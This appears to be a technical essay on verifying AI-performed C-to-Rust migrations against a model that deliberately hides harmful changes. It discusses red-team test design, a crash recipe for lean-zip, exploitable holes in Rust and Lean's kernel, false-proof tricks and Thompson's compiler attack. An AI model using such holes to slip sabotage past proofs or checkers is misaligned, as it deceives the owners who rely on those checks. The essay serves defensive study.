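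No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested these checks on changes that a model deliberately hid in a translation. The closest are the tests by Hassnain and by Dasu and colleagues, who planted faults to measure their own checks. Other studies look at accidental vulnerabilities. *When Code Crosses Borders* (2025) examines whether models introduce or keep vulnerabilities when they translate code, with security experts marking each one by hand. Several language models also judged the translations. Their judgments scored 79% on a measure that combines missed vulnerabilities with false alarms, so they were far from reliable even for faults that nobody had tried to hide. *Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (2025) had models translate programs that others had labelled secure or insecure, to see whether translation removes old flaws or adds new ones.

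### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start from real C programs and complete Rust translations. One team would plant changes in the translations, and another would run the checks. The first team should know which methods the second will use, since an attacker could know this too. A model could take the role of the first team. A change would count only if the first team proved with a working demonstration that it does real harm. Otherwise, the score would depend partly on harmless changes.

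Some of the changes should violate the specification and some should not, because testing only violations would overstate what a proof achieves. The second team should write its specifications before it sees the translations, just as people had to approve Signal's specifications before the agents began their proofs.

Some of the translations should contain no planted change, and the checking team should not know which. Suppose 10 of 1,000 translations contain a planted change and the proof fails for all 10. If the proof also fails for 6% of the other 990, about the share that R2C2 could not prove, there will be 69 failures, and only one in seven will come from a planted change. The owner has to investigate every failure, and any estimate of the effort the method requires should include this work.

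Each method should also get the same budget. The fuzzers need good starting files, sanitizers and a comparison with the C program. A proof that has not finished when the money runs out should count as a failure to approve the translation. The report should list the outcome for each change.

Testers would need many more than seven changes. By the 3/*n* rule, a method has to catch about 60 changes without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 20. Testers would need that many for each kind of change they want to draw conclusions about, such as skipped permission checks or memory errors. At R2C2's average price of $2.91, one attempt at each of 60 short programs would cost about $175, so most of the expense would be paying people to design the changes and check that they do harm.

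## A verified zlib with a bug: what still has to be trusted

zlib is a compression library that programs use for ZIP archives, PNG images and much else. Ten AI agents, working without human help, wrote a version of it in Lean, called lean-zip, and proved it correct. In 2026 a researcher had Claude attack this version over a weekend. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that 105 million fuzzing runs exposed no memory error in the verified code. They did expose a buffer overflow in Lean itself, and a way to crash lean-zip with a tiny file.

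Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. Its compiler turns Lean functions into C and links them to a *runtime*, a support library in C++ that reserves memory and reads files. One of lean-zip's main theorems is about compressing data and decompressing it again:

decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*, for all *data* smaller than 1 gigabyte

Other proofs cover parts of the compression method, such as the checksums, but no theorem covers the code that opens a ZIP archive and finds the files inside.

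The researcher removed the proofs and documentation first, in case Claude gave up early on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 attack files by hand. An archive of 156 bytes is enough to cause the overflow:

1. The archive's header claims that the compressed file inside takes up 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits.
2. lean-zip's archive reader passes this number to Lean's file-reading function without comparing it with the real size of the archive.
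3. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own bookkeeping. The sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes.
4. It then reads up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes from the archive into that space, and whatever doesn't fit overwrites other memory.

If the header instead lists a size of a few exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the sum doesn't wrap, but the runtime fails to reserve that much memory and stops the program. The ordinary `unzip` tool avoids this by checking the listed size against the file.

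The theorem is still true, but it covers only two mathematical functions on byte arrays, neither of which opens an archive or allocates memory. Applying it to the running program also requires assuming that Lean's compiler and runtime execute those functions correctly, and that assumption was false. The theorem did not cover the archive reader, which is the first code to handle an untrusted file.

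The theorem also covers `decompress` only on data that `compress` produced, and an attacker can send other data. By itself, it doesn't rule out a backdoor in `decompress` that is triggered by a file no legitimate compressor would produce. The proofs contribute little to the verified code's clean fuzzing result, because Lean's type system already prevents most memory errors.

Lean's runtime is only one part of the trusted computing base. In 2026, researchers also found serious faults in specifications, compilers, libraries and proof checkers.

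### Specifications that miss the program

Tolmach and Klaus's warning about AI-written proofs is essentially about two things that no proof checker can verify: whether the formal model matches the code, and whether the specification matches what people want.

Tolmach and Klaus take an example of a bad model of a program from a benchmark called SysMoBench. Its developers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd keeps its copies consistent, which etcd does using a published protocol called Raft. Claude essentially returned the specification in the appendix of the Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Leading AI models' descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real program. In a migration, this kind of mistake would hide any protection that the source code adds to the textbook version.

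Another benchmark, FaithformBench, shows how a false statement can become provable. Researchers gave a model this incorrect step to write in Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from a condition that is never true, so Lean would accept a proof of the step.

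An owner can detect this trick by asking for an example that meets all of a theorem's conditions. An empty file meets those of lean-zip's theorem. A specification that is merely too weak is harder to detect. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus. Some of the specifications accepted wrong outputs or left out necessary conditions on the input, and the models that judged them missed a quarter of the failures.

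### Holes in safe Rust

In work that Anthropic published in December 2026, researchers asked Claude to prove that safe Rust prevents misuse of memory. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that Claude instead found several dozen problems. One is a five-line program with no unsafe code that reads freed memory.

The program has a two-dimensional array that contains a `Box`, the owning pointer that caused the double free in Bun. It takes a mutable reference to one element using two indices. The expression for the second index moves the inner array away and drops it, which frees the boxed value. The compiler should reject this, but it doesn't detect that the move conflicts with the reference, so the program ends up with a reference to freed memory.

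Rust's developers traced the fault to a change in April 2019, and it was still open on December 3. They have about 178 similar issues open. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) describes another, reported in October. The Rust project considers accidental damage from that one unlikely because exploiting it requires deliberately malicious code.

That is reassuring about honest mistakes, but a model that plants changes could deliberately use such a hole to put a memory error into a translation, and `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` would not stop it. Miri reports the five-line program's error, but only if a test runs the code. R2C2's theorem gives better protection here because it applies to the compiled LLVM IR, where reading freed memory breaks refinement on any input the C handles properly.

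The Anthropic researchers also found more than 100 faults in Linux's eBPF verifier, which Heimdall uses to reject unsafe translations.

Safe Rust also depends on the standard library, which contains a lot of unsafe code. In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, Cook, Delmas and colleagues count about 34,000 functions in the library. Roughly 7,500 are unsafe, and another 3,000 are safe to call but contain unsafe code. Over three years, developers reported more than 74 faults that undermined the library's safety guarantees.

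Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, adds several that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found with an AI scanning system. Some of them let a program written entirely in safe Rust trigger undefined behaviour. Bae sorts them by what the unsafe code wrongly relied on. The examples below are invented to show how each kind can go wrong:

| The library relies on | How this can fail |
|---|---|
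| Other code not panicking | A sorting function takes an item out of a list and calls the program's comparison function. The comparison panics, and the cleanup frees the item twice. |
| The program's own functions being correct | A list claims to have ten items but supplies 12, and the library has reserved memory for ten. |
| The operating system | A system call reports that it wrote more bytes than the buffer holds, and the library reads them all. |

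A translating model writes the comparison functions and list types itself, so it could exploit faults in the first two rows.

Cook and colleagues run an open campaign to verify the library. Their tool generated 16,748 proof tasks, and the bounded model checker Kani completed 11,970, equivalent to about a third of the library's functions. These checks cover errors such as out-of-bounds access, but not data races or forbidden overlaps between references. Only 989 functions have also passed a check against a written contract.

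This doesn't make C the safer choice, because a C program also depends on a compiler and a standard library, and it lacks most of Rust's checks. But safe Rust is not always memory-safe, so a proof that assumes it is relies on an assumption that is slightly too strong.

### A false proof that two checkers accepted

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture. He had produced the disproof with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, both accepted the disproof.

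*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains how the disproof passed both checkers. For certain data types, Lean's kernel builds a simplified helper type and checks that instead. The helper type omits parameters that no field uses, so the kernel never checked them. An invalid expression in one of those parameters could lead to a contradiction, from which anything follows. nanoda did check these parameters, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug that let an expression in the disproof through. That bug had been fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean.

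Lean's normal front end would have rejected the invalid expression. To bypass the front end, a proof author has to use a Lean program to send the definition directly to the kernel. An AI agent that writes proofs can do this too. De Moura argues that restricting such programs would not help, since an attacker could also alter Lean's files or memory, and that the kernel must reject bad definitions by itself.

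The fix came within an hour of the report. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe another fix that summer, for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found a few days earlier with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A security notice from Openwall (2026) quotes de Moura: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, questions the value of a second checker. He works on Isabelle, another proof assistant, and knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, De Moura reported a counterexample. An OpenAI model had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. But Lean's later release notes mention another false proof that both the kernel and nanoda accepted.

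Two proof checkers are in one way a weaker defence than two reviewers. A bug gets past two reviewers only if both miss it, but a false proof can get past two checkers that have different bugs, because its author can write it to exploit both. The second checker still makes the attack harder, since the author needs an unpatched bug in each checker and must exploit both in the same proof.

Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes one of these, con-leche, which Claude wrote and verified under Breitner's supervision. The theorem states that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent, assuming that set theory is. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) points out that the compiler or runtime could still introduce an error, as in lean-zip. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche from Lean to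 Rust and proved with Aeneas that the Rust version refines the original algorithm. The two versions use different compilers and runtimes, so a compiler or runtime bug is unlikely to affect both.

This is a small AI code migration with a refinement proof. The verification is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let through a false proof about con-leche, but only if the proof exploited the bug, either by accident or because its author intended it.

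Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to. Still, the precaution takes little time or effort. The command `lake check --paranoid` rechecks a Lean project with the official kernel and four others, and con-leche checks Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds.

A proof's author can also make it depend on the compiler by using Lean's `native_decide` option, a shortcut that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as part of the proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses a mismatch between compiled code and its mathematical definition to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. For a request for one byte at an enormous position in a text, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Combining the two answers produced a contradiction, from which the "proof"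 followed. Lean's list of axioms for the proof revealed the shortcut, so an owner who inspected that list would have noticed it.

### Thompson's attack and Wheeler's defence

The faults so far were accidents. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a deliberate attack on a compiler in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It relies on the fact that developers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the previous one:

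1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program.
2. The attacker adds another change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles itself.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the result.
4. The attacker restores the original source code.

Anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler now finds nothing wrong. But the installed compiler inserts the backdoor when it compiles the login program, and it produces another infected compiler when it compiles its own clean source, so the attack can continue through many versions.

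David A. Wheeler developed a defence called *diverse double-compiling*, which uses a second, independent compiler. Write *C*(*s*) for the program that compiler *C* produces from source code *s*. Let *A* be the installed compiler, *s* its source code and *T* the second compiler. *A* must be able to reproduce itself exactly, so *A*(*s*) = *A*. The owner then does the following:

1. Compile the source with the second compiler to get *B* = *T*(*s*).
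2. Use *B* to compile the same source again, which gives *B*(*s*).
3. Check that *B*(*s*) and *A* are identical, bit for bit.

*B* and *A* usually contain different instructions, because different compilers produced them. But if *A* is clean, both carry out the algorithm in *s*, and so they produce the same output from the same input:

*B*(*s*) = *A*(*s*) = *A*

If *A* contains Thompson's attack, it has code that does not come from *s*. *B*(*s*) lacks that code, so the comparison fails. *T* may have bugs or a backdoor, as long as they don't affect these compilations. The method also needs compilers that give the same output for the same source, so they can't put things like the current time in the program.

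A match shows that the installed compiler corresponds to its source code, but the source code can still have bugs. The bug that lets safe Rust read freed memory is in the published source, so both results would contain it.

Thompson's attack is a concern mainly if the translating model can also change the computer that builds the program. The model could then deliver a clean translation and modify the compiler instead. Building the final version on a machine the agents cannot reach, with a compiler from elsewhere, is a simpler defence than double-compiling and should come first.

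### Proofs about the machine code

A proof about the compiled program avoids the problem because it covers whatever instructions the compiler produced. Theorem's no-crash proofs and DeepMind's work on Signal take this approach on RISC-V and ARM processors, and Leip's team at Zellic is extending it to x86.

What the owner has to trust changes as follows:

| | Proof about Rust source code | Proof about machine code |
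|---|---|---|
| Specification and proof checker | Trusted | Trusted |
| Formal description | Rust and any library functions without proofs | The processor and the system calls |
| Compiler | Trusted | Not trusted |
| Standard library and runtime | Trusted where the proof only describes them | Covered, because their code is in the program |
| Processor and operating system | Trusted | Trusted to match their descriptions |

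Trying to prove memory safety for lean-zip's archive reader at the machine-code level would have exposed the overflow in Lean's runtime, because the compiled program includes the runtime's instructions. The same applies to most of the faults in Rust's compiler and standard library.

The price is a description of the processor and operating system, along with assumptions about how they behave. Leip lists several for the program that his team verified:

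- The processor is the same model as in the team's test machine.
- Linux never refuses a request for memory.
- Nothing outside the program interferes with it.
- The program runs as a single thread and contains all its library code.

The second assumption excludes failures like lean-zip running out of memory. The third excludes attacks like the race in `install`. Leip's theorem also allows the program to crash while the C library starts up, before the program's own code begins, but limits what the process may do in that case.

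A company can easily satisfy some of these assumptions, for example by buying the right processors. Others describe an environment that an attacker may be able to change, so the owner has to check them for each program. The description of the processor can also be wrong, but anyone can test it by running instructions on a real chip and comparing the results with the description.

### Who writes the specification

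If an AI model writes the translation, the formal description and the proof, the owner can still use the specification to say what the program should do. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) doubts that people can check the specification well. A bug report is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the program on the reported input. A proof covers every input, but a mistake in a definition, a formal model or the proof checker can make it worthless without anyone noticing.

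Keles argues that people could rely on older verified software, such as CompCert and the seL4 operating-system kernel, because experts had reviewed it at length and built other systems on it. Even so, the software had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of software about tenfold and the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, which those experts cannot keep up with. Proofs about machine code remove the need to trust the compiler, but Keles thinks this solves only a small part of the problem.

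Keles is still optimistic about verification, and mainly wants people to name the properties that were verified instead of calling whole programs verified. lean-zip is a good argument for this, because someone who hears that it is "verified" would expect the verification to include opening an archive.

Leip answers such doubts by arguing that nobody has to read the proofs. The checker and the description of the processor need a careful review once, and each program's specification is much shorter than its proof. SymCrypt supports this, since its specification is about a sixth as long as its Rust code, and a person could read it in 14 hours at 200 lines an hour. Reading a million lines of code at that speed would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. With SymCrypt's proportions, the specification for a program of that size would be about 170,000 lines long and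 would still take five months to read.

The reply is convincing for mistakes visible in the text, because a competent reader has a fair chance of noticing when a specification demands the wrong result. Omissions are much harder to notice, and a specification may be short because it leaves out a lot. lean-zip's main theorem takes up a few lines, and nothing in them suggests there is an archive reader.

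An AI system can also find many more bugs when it knows the right rules. Anthropic's researchers tested Claude on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed. Claude found eight when it tried to prove the code correct without being told the code's rules, and all 21 when the researchers supplied them. This probably overstates what an owner could achieve, since the researchers knew the bugs when they chose the rules. But it suggests that an owner would do better to write down the rules than to look for violations.

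In a migration, the owner can check an executable specification by differential fuzzing against the old program. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this method for formal models in general. Someone who did not write the translation should write and check the specification, because a model that plants a change could otherwise write a specification that allows it.

Keles also points out that parts of a program close to the user, such as the interface, have no mathematical definition of correctness. This is a smaller obstacle in a migration than in new software. The owner can require the target to show the same screen as the source after the same clicks, without defining what a good screen is.
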